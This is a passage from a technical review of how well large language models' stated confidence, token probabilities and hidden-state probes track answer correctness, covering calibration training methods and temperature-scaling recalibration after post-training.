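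*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, Google DeepMind, 2026) examined what a model's stated confidence measures. Four models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B without extended thinking) answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. They then saw their answers again and had to choose between showing each one to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". They had not been told about this second task when they gave their ratings.

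The confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen letter. The ratings were better at predicting which answers the model would later stand by than which were correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 when the models chose from labelled classes and 0.20 when they gave a number, compared with 0.018 for letter probabilities.

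A model that withholds every answer it has rated low would produce the same pattern, even if its ratings reflected only the evidence for the answer. To test this, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything they shared with the letter probabilities. The remainder still predicted the later decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. The ratings therefore seem to partly reflect a willingness to commit that is separate from the evidence. The main pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. The risk for users is that a model more willing to commit will state higher confidence without being right more often.

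### Whether the advantage has lasted

Several comparisons since 2023 favour token probability over stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 paper on four models, reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for letter probabilities, but only the letter probabilities had been through a calibration step. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares raw scores and also reports a higher ECE for stated confidence in every model, by 0.286 to 0.582. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

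Studies disagree partly because an answer's token probability depends on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The table shows averages over 20 combinations of five open chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question sets.

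| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token probability measured after the bare question, but a lower one than the token probability measured after the original prompt. Counting only clear cases, changing the prompt changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations. The two token probabilities had almost the same average ECE, but their errors ran in opposite directions. The mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, usually below the models' accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, above accuracy in all 20 combinations.

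Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer. A chat model would normally answer a bare question with a sentence, so it probably gives a name alone a low probability even when it is sure of the fact. The probability measured after the original prompt describes the answer in the setting where the model wrote it, though neither figure is the model's true confidence. By that measure, asking these small models to state their confidence had no advantage over using their probabilities.

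Kim and Kang also tested what affects the model's stated confidence. They supplied the answers and had the model write only the probability. The model gave a right answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Replacing an accepted spelling of a right answer with the standard one raised confidence by 0.114, about twice as much.

These results show that the advantage was not a general property of post-trained models. They do not refute Tian and colleagues, who found it most consistently in much larger closed models. It is hard to test whether the advantage still holds for the largest closed models, because outsiders often cannot see their token probabilities.

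### A few round numbers

Models also state their confidence on a coarse scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer to questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro most often gave 100, for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, for 42.1% of its answers, and 85% of those were right.

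By a rough calculation, the answers Gemini scores at 100 contribute about 0.14 (0.684 × 0.21) of its ECE of 0.15, and the answers GPT-5.2 scores at 95 contribute about 0.04 (0.421 × 0.10) of its 0.08. Lowering these scores would repair the calibration, but Gemini would still give the same score to two thirds of its answers, whether right or wrong.

Confidence scores still cluster on a shorter scale. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-32B rated its confidence in its film review labels from 0 to 9, it used seven values and mostly chose 8 or 9. Dai and Wang found a modest benefit from a scale of 0 to 20. They used a ratio meant to show how much of the available information about correctness reaches the confidence score, where 1 means all of it. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.74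 to 0.79 for Gemini and from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. Both halves of the ratio, as they define it, come from the same confidence scores, so differences this small need caution. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the answers out, because the models stayed near the top.

### When a model repeats what it doubts

A model may give the same wrong answer every time while stating moderate confidence in it, or state high confidence in an answer it would change on the next attempt. Studies disagree about whether agreement between sampled answers or stated confidence is more useful. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on ten sets of factual questions, using 20 samples per question. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.90 and stated confidence 0.70. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining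 several facts, agreement had an AUROC of 0.55 and stated confidence 0.65.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on TriviaQA. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. This test is too small to overturn the larger one, because it had 100 questions, on which the models made nine and eight errors, and three samples can produce only four levels of agreement. The errors are more informative, since all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of the nine cases and two of the eight.

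On harder questions, agreement among a model's answers can be a poor sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other 89% of the time on average. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement predicted correctness in all 12 combinations of model and test, but the rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.6.

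### Teaching GPT-3 with arithmetic

Prompting relies on whatever link a model already has between the numbers it states and its accuracy, but training can create that link. Lin and colleagues did this in 2022 with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The model had only been pretrained, so they were teaching it a new skill rather than repairing damage from preference training.

They wrote a program that generates 21 kinds of arithmetic question, which they divided further by the number of digits and the number format. GPT-3 was good at some of these sub-tasks and hopeless at others, in ways that differ from human difficulty, so copying how people express doubt would not have helped. For each sub-task in the training set, the team sampled 100 questions, collected GPT-3's answers and computed the share that were right:

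$$\hat p_T = \frac{\text{right answers on sub-task } T}{\text{questions sampled from } T}.$$

This share became the training label for every answer in the sub-task. If GPT-3 got 19 of 100 questions right, all 100 answers received the label "19%", including the 19 correct ones. The label is too low for questions that are much easier than the rest of their sub-task. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" may get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most products of two-digit numbers wrong.

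Averaging over each sub-task makes the model's most likely label the calibrated one. If the team had instead labelled each right answer "100%" and each wrong answer "0%", a well-trained model would give "100%" a probability of 0.7 and "0%" a probability of 0.3 on a sub-task with 70% accuracy. It would then state 100% every time it wrote out its most likely label. With averaging, the most likely label is 70%.

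Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 2,700 examples of addition, subtraction and similar tasks, and stopped when further training no longer improved the scores on individual questions. They then switched to two other sets of questions. "Multiply-divide" has new operations, and "Multi-answer" has questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on Multi-answer, so a calibrated model had to be much more confident on Multi-answer. The table shows the Brier score of each method.

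| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated percentages were by far the best on Multi-answer, although they were still too low on average. On Multiply-divide, they did no better than the constant guess and worse than both kinds of token probability. The trained model seemed to output only percentages that had appeared as labels in training. Its calibration was much better on the training tasks than on either test, so its training generalized only partly.

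The model might have learned only surface rules, such as giving lower confidence for longer numbers. A simple classifier given the digits, the operator and the number format scored 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide, where lower is better. A version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in words scored 0.290 and 0.127. The rules thus explain nearly all of its performance on Multi-answer but not on Multiply-divide. Putting 50 solved examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some information about its own reliability and needed only to learn how to report it.

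### Learning from agreement before learning from answers

Making labels like those of Lin and colleagues requires an answer key. Ni and colleagues propose a two-stage method, EliCal, to get most of the training signal without one. In the first stage, a model gives its most likely answer to each of about 560,000 factual questions and also samples 20 answers to each. The target confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most likely answer. The second stage uses only 1,000 questions, and the target confidence is the share of samples that are correct.

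EliCal trains only a LoRA adapter with one extra output layer, which reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and produces a numerical confidence before the model answers. The original weights stay fixed, so the model's answers do not change. The model does not write the confidence in its reply. The table shows the average AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B. Training used questions from the familiar sets but not the unfamiliar ones.

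| Method | Answer-key labels | Familiar sets | Unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between 20 samples | none | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| First stage only | none | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Second stage only | 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal reached 98% of the AUROC achieved by training on all the labels. It achieved about 95% of the gain above chance, which is a fairer measure. The first stage alone did almost as well as drawing 20 samples, and it required reading the question only once.

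EliCal needs fewer answer keys but doesn't save computation. It generates 21 replies to each of 560,000 questions, about 12 million in total, and another model has to compare them. Far fewer would have been enough, since two samples per question instead of 20 gave the same final AUROC of 0.844.

The 1,000 labels also helped the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the first stage alone had an AUROC of 0.54, because the model often repeated its wrong answers, and the labels raised it to 0.82. The first stage was more important when the type of question changed. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions are very different from the training questions, EliCal beat the version without the first stage even when that version had all 560,000 labels.

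### Predicting what the model will think afterwards

A model has more information for judging its confidence once it has written an answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. In nearly all settings, the estimate made after answering was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the largest gains on mathematics. It also costs more than twice as much, because the model has to produce the whole answer first.

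Kale's method trains a predictor to estimate, before an open model answers, what a probe would estimate afterward. The probe reads the model's internal state after it has answered and learns from an answer key to predict whether the answer is right. If the probe outputs 0.7 for an answer, the early predictor learns to output 0.7 from the model's state before it answered. The early predictor could instead be trained directly on whether each answer was right, but those labels are always 1 or 0 and so contain much more chance variation. The table shows the average AUROC for the five open models.

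| Questions | Before answering, trained on right or wrong | Before answering, trained on the later estimate | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, the method recovers about half to three quarters of the gap between the early and late predictors. (Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps by averaging the ratios of individual models.) The gains start from a low base, however, and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics is not a reliable guide to any single answer.

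Kale also reports that the method beats direct training when both use as few as 25 examples. That comparison is uneven because the probe that supplies the 0.7 was trained on the full set of roughly 1,000 graded answers, so the new predictor indirectly used all of those labels. The predictors transferred to new question sets of the same kind, but did much worse when moved, for example, from factual questions to mathematics.

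### Putting the estimate into words

Users see the confidence estimates from EliCal and Kale's predictor only if a developer displays them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a way to make the model state such an estimate itself. It trains three copies of Qwen3-14B that differ only in their training target, which is a probe's output, the agreement between samples, or the confidence the model originally stated.

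Each copy reproduced its target's pattern, including on questions unlike those in training. The copy trained on its own old numbers barely changed. The copy trained on the probe stayed within about 0.16 of it on average, even on the quarter of questions where the probe and the old stated numbers differed most. Supervised training can therefore make a model's stated confidence follow almost any signal, so the quality of the result depends on the signal.

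Reasoning models respond to the same treatment, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Models that began with CalibSFT, a supervised training stage for stated confidence, improved whether the team used the written number or measured confidence another way. One alternative avoids the round-number problem by averaging over all ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by their probabilities. Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so a model split evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 scores about 0.75. With that measure, AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar questions, and the Brier score on unfamiliar ones fell from 0.312 to 0.228.

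### What the training teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models, which answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning. They trained each model, with an adapter and one extra output layer, to predict before answering how much probability it would give to the right option. They then tested the models on topics absent from the training questions.

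The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of this difference comes from a change of method, because the team asked the models to write a percentage before training and read their confidence predictions from an added layer afterwards.

A correlation of 0.73 could mean that the models had learned when they were right, or only when they were sure. To tell these apart, the team also measured output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option:

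$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to option B and 0.01 to each of three others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if it is not.

On medical questions, the predictions of a trained Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test differed from the training questions only in difficulty and operation, while the medical test covered specialties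 that the model had not seen in training.

The difference seems to come from how far the test questions are from the training questions. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, predictions tracked consistency more closely the further a question was from the nearest training examples. During training, the models learned to track consistency early and learned their accuracy on the training questions later.

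Lin and colleagues' arithmetic labels teach the second kind of knowledge directly, since they are GPT-3's success rates on each type of sum. This fits the trained model's poorer calibration when the types changed. The results for EliCal fit too, because its training on agreement between samples carried over best to MMLU. But its 1,000 labels also helped greatly on five unfamiliar question sets, so knowledge of accuracy can generalize further than Yax and colleagues found. Those sets may have been similar enough to the training questions, since they had the same open format and most came from Wikipedia.

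A model with no other evidence can sensibly base its confidence on how consistent its answers are, and this can even produce good calibration. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one option in each of 100 questions on a new topic, and that option is right in 80 of them. The best single prediction of its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78, which is right on average. But the 20 confident errors receive the same 0.78 as the 80 right answers, so no threshold on the model's confidence can separate them. To find the errors, a developer needs graded answers on that topic or a similar one, or a check against a source outside the model.

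## A forecasting model's hidden states: what probes recover

Post-training could make a model overconfident by erasing its information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or by leaving that information in place but keeping it from reaching the output. In the second case, a developer could read the uncertainty from inside the model without retraining it. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text).

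### What a probe can prove

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations at one layer as a vector $x$, and mark each answer right or wrong. The model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe turns the activations into a probability with the logistic formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are the only numbers the researchers fit. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 0.85 gives 0.70, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting minimizes the logarithmic score.

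A probe can be well calibrated even if the activations contain no information, because it can assign every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, as the constant forecaster does. A low ECE therefore shows mainly that the researchers had graded answers to fit the probe on. The AUROC is the evidence that the activations contain something useful.

A high AUROC shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because fitting the probe doesn't involve what the model does next. The information may also be present when the AUROC is low, but in another layer, at another token, or in a form that a simple probe cannot recover.

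A probe may also pick up clues in the question's wording that a classifier could use without access to the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked this for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on the test suite that supplied their training prompts, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from elsewhere.

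### An eight-billion-parameter forecaster

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search for hidden uncertainty. It studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis made from Qwen3-8B with a form of RLVR. The questions are about news events, such as where a court hearing will take place, and most come with a few news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. It was right about 37% of the time, but its average stated confidence was about 50%. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed that average, although agreement among the model's repeated answers fell from 66% to 30%.

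The team trained probes at all 36 layers and at seven positions, from the start of the reasoning to its end. At each position, they tried three ways of combining the activations of all the tokens so far. A mean-pooling probe averages them, and an attention probe takes a weighted average with learned weights. A covariance probe computes

$$\frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR),$$

where $X$ holds the activations of the $N$ tokens, and $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices that each pick out 64 features. The result records which pairs of features tend to occur together. This made 756 probes, which the team tested on ten answers to each of 302 questions.

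Probes worked best on layers 19 to 24, where they reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had begun to reason. At that point, the text so far is the same for all ten answers to a question, so the probe gives them the same score, and its AUROC comes entirely from separating easier questions from harder ones.

Some of what probes recover may simply be whether an article contained the answer. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when one did, and on 26% to 33% when none did. By a rough calculation, a classifier given only this information would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

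Reasoning added little information that the probe could recover, and an experiment on a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecaster from the same family suggests why. When the team made this model answer without reasoning, its stated confidence was almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. On 67% of questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

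The probe types differed mainly in calibration. Attention and covariance probes separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were much better calibrated. The usual explanation, that more fitted weights lead to overfitting, does not work here because the covariance probe has more than sixty times as many weights as the attention probe.

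The team chose a covariance probe applied to layer 21 activations from late in the reasoning. They seem to have picked it using results on the test questions, which would slightly inflate its scores there. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
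| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe was no better than the forecaster's stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its confidence levels were more accurate. The forecaster was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93 and 44% of the time when it stated about 0.75, though it was nearly calibrated below 0.5. For separating right answers from wrong ones, its stated probabilities were as informative as the probe, but on a distorted scale, even though the paper's title suggests that the forecaster knows more than it says.

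The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on graded answers, while the stated probability was not corrected. In a separate test on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state its confidence accurately, the corrected stated probability had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. On new kinds of forecasting question, the probe kept its advantage over the stated probability without further fitting, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera's news.

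The GLM models provide better evidence that hidden states contain information missing from a model's stated confidence. Probes on these models had AUROCs 0.09 to 0.10 higher than stated confidence did. Some of the models' reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability. Excluding those cases reduced the probe's advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, the advantage was 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

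### Whether the model uses the signal

Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated forecast by more than five points, and in 107 of them the written reasoning showed no change beyond the usual variation between samples. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. A probe can therefore reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. But the forecast and the probe's estimate come from the same activations, so a shared shift does not show that the forecast depends on the signal the probe reads.

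Changing the activations gives stronger evidence that a model uses what a probe recovers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* changes them in Gemma 3 27B at the last token before the answer, and concludes that an internal confidence signal drives the model's decision to abstain. Activations at that token predicted both the stated confidence and the letter probabilities, and neither added much to what the activations explained. At the last token of the question, before the answer options, the activations predicted almost nothing, so a probe there would have missed the signal.

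Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B into pieces that each reach an answer. They then trained probes on the final layer at the end of each piece to predict whether its answer was correct. On competition mathematics, the probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, so the models were not making full use of this information when deciding when to stop.

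### A reported loss of the signal

Yao and colleagues, whose calibration results for reasoning models appeared earlier, used probes and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and held out a fifth of the questions for testing. The probe's accuracy rose for models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. It fell sharply for models trained with only one of the two, and Yao and colleagues concluded that these models had lost part of their uncertainty information.

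| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy, comparison model to reasoning model | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% to 70.8% | 68.1% to 70.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 61.1% to 65.1% | 61.1% to 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 54.5% to 34.4% | 54.5% to 34.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 53.9% to 15.5% | 45.4% to 15.5% |
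| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT alone | 63.2% to 47.2% | 63.2% to 47.2% |

The last column, which comes from the paper's separate tests of factual accuracy, undermines the conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. Either the printed numbers are wrong, or the probes labelled every question "right", which would make each probe's accuracy equal its model's. Even if the 15.5% figure is correct, it doesn't show that information was lost, because there are only two labels and reversing all of that probe's predictions would make it right 84.5% of the time.

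Other measurements also make a large loss unlikely, at least for models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero's weights had moved by an average of 0.00004 from its base model's. The weights of GLM-4-Z1-32B had moved about 290 times as far, and its probe reportedly improved. In a preliminary run on other models, Tsatsos found that checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. A small change could still damage one signal, but the table does not show that it did.

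### Few studies compare the same model before and after

The cleanest test would be to train a correctness probe on the same model just before and just after RLHF or DPO. Few studies have done this, and the closest alternatives each measure something else.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to tell true statements from false ones, such as "The city of New York is in the United States". They then applied these probes to two post-trained versions. On the fully post-trained model, their accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of probes trained directly on that model. Results were similar for the SFT-only version.

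The method can detect changes, since it showed that post-training changed the direction in the activations that controls refusals. But recognizing a false statement about a city is a different task from recognizing one's own mistakes. The team also tested whether overconfidence comes from "entropy neurons", which, like temperature, flatten or sharpen the output probabilities without changing their order. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they do not explain the overconfidence.

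*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) addresses this question most directly. Their probe on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model answered new questions correctly. They also found a direction for stated confidence by subtracting the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings of the same question. Adding or subtracting multiples of the base model's direction changed the confidence that the post-trained versions stated. Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 87.8% without this intervention and ranged from 11.4% to 95.8% as they varied the multiple.

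Miao and Ungar's experiment shows that the mechanism for stating high or low confidence survives post-training. It does not show whether the information that should determine that confidence also survives, because the direction they transferred controls stated confidence, not correctness. The experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that post-trained models fail to read out a signal they still have.

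Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning made many measures of the models' output uncertainty less well calibrated and less like human uncertainty. Their probes predicted how divided a group of older adults were over each of 421 general-knowledge questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the human disagreement, compared with 0.32 for the best measure of the model's output.

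The activations therefore contain information about uncertainty that the output does not show. But the probes were trained to predict human disagreement, and a model could represent which questions people disagree on without representing whether its own answer is right.

Post-training changes some of a model's internal structure. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for ordinary falsehoods transferred to sycophantic lies much better in base models than in chat models, so post-training had made the models' representations of the two less alike. After post-training, a probe that detects one kind of error may therefore miss another.

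*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found that a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. Training had also made the model more accurate, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot. Without a probe, we can't tell whether the model had lost the information it needed to spot its errors or had stopped reporting it.

### Task, training and position

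The probe's position is one of three differences that could in principle explain why Yao and colleagues found a loss where others found a signal. The Gemma result shows that position matters, and a model's hidden states cannot indicate whether it will solve a hard problem until it has worked through it. But position alone does not explain the loss on trivia well. The forecaster's probes worked before any reasoning, and EliCal predicted accuracy on factual questions from the last question token of a post-trained model, although it also trained an adapter.

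The task probably matters more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in both studies, with a supposed loss on trivia and a strong signal on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that the probe worked much better on this model than on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Learning from long worked solutions may strengthen the signal of correctness in a model's hidden states on mathematics but not on factual questions. The comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the distilled model was trained from the base version of Llama, not the instruction-tuned one. Probes also transfer poorly between tasks. One trained on grade-school word problems had an AUROC of 0.56 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.67 for one trained on the puzzles.

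The effect of the training method is the hardest to isolate. Sarfati and colleagues probed Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics before and after further reinforcement learning that rewarded both right answers and accurate confidence. AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.929, so the signal was at least as strong afterward. But the released Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, and the probe's training questions overlapped with those used in the reinforcement learning, so the team warns against concluding that training leaves the representation unchanged.

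On balance, the evidence suggests that the signal survives post-training in at least some tasks, because the one reported loss rests on unreliable numbers. No study shows that it survives at full strength. Researchers could test this directly on the published weights of Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, using the same questions and probe positions at every stage and measuring AUROC instead of accuracy.

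## Recalibrating a finished model: Anthropic's single temperature and later methods

Calibration-aware fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and a probe needs the model's activations and graded answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a simpler method on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but dividing its logits by a single number, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three tests.

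### What the temperature does

If $z_i$ is the model's logit for option $i$, temperature scaling gives it the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ is the same as raising every original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. If a model gives two options 98% and 2%, the odds are 49 to 1. At $T = 2.5$ they become $49^{0.4} \approx 4.7$ to 1, so the confidence falls to about 83%. A confidence of 60% falls only to 54%.

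Kadavath and colleagues expected the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions onto the behavior that earns the most reward. If training only sharpens the predictions, a temperature can undo the change. In the DPO example with even starting odds, training raised the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$, and a temperature of $1/\beta$ would restore them exactly. Anthropic's earlier work also suggests sharpening, since on a test of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

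The team called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix. The drop in AUROC that Ma and colleagues found after RLVR is a distortion of this kind.

### What one number cannot do

Dividing by $T$ never changes which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, the ranking of questions by confidence also stays the same, and so does the AUROC. With more options, the ranking can shift a little. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.50 on one question and splits the rest evenly among three others, while on another question it gives two options 0.49 each. At $T = 2.5$ the top confidences become 0.34 and 0.41, which reverses their order. These shifts are a side effect of the scaling, which isn't designed to lower confidence on wrong answers in particular.

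Someone also has to choose $T$, usually by minimizing the logarithmic score on graded questions from the task at hand, but such questions may not exist. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested recalibration with only five graded examples per task. The table averages their results for Llama 2 70B Chat over the 57 subjects of MMLU, counting each subject equally.

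| How the team chose the temperature | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE rose |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.174 | – |
| Fitted to five graded examples | 0.150 | 23 |
| Fixed at 2.5 | 0.112 | 15 |
| Fitted to the base model's probabilities | 0.096 | 8 |

Anthropic's temperature of 2.5, chosen for a different model, gave better calibration than a temperature fitted to five answers. But it made calibration worse in 15 subjects, all of which started with an ECE below 0.16. In jurisprudence, the ECE rose from 0.072 to 0.235. The two best rows are hard to tell apart because the smallest subjects have only about 100 questions, and a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE near 0.10 by chance on so few.

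### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

He and colleagues also asked what post-training changes. When a model faces a multiple-choice question, it is uncertain about which option is right and about how to reply: it might begin with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". They write the probability of a reply $y$ in format $F$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

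If a model begins its answer with a letter 60% of the time and chooses A in 70% of those cases, the probability of "A" as its first token is only 0.42. This is why base models looked underconfident without examples in the prompt. Five solved examples removed the uncertainty about format, and the remaining uncertainty about the answer was well calibrated. The same examples barely changed the calibration of the post-trained models, which were overconfident with or without them.

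To separate format from answer, the team wrote the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on, with the opening bracket carrying the format and the letter carrying the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 13B to judge whether two questions were duplicates, computing the loss on the bracket alone, on the letter alone, or on both. On MMLU, the version trained on the bracket alone had learned the format and was about as accurate and well calibrated as the base model with five examples in its prompt, while the other two were overconfident.

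The loss was the same proper scoring rule in all three, so the harm probably came from moving between tasks, with the certainty the model learned on an easy two-way question carrying over to hard exam questions. The experiment suggests that post-training could teach format without changing the answer probabilities, but He and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. Nobody knows how to separate format from answer in an open-ended reply.

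### Fitting the temperature to the base model

The last row of the table uses the base model in place of an answer key. For each task, He and colleagues chose the $T$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x_i)\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z_i/T)\bigr),$$

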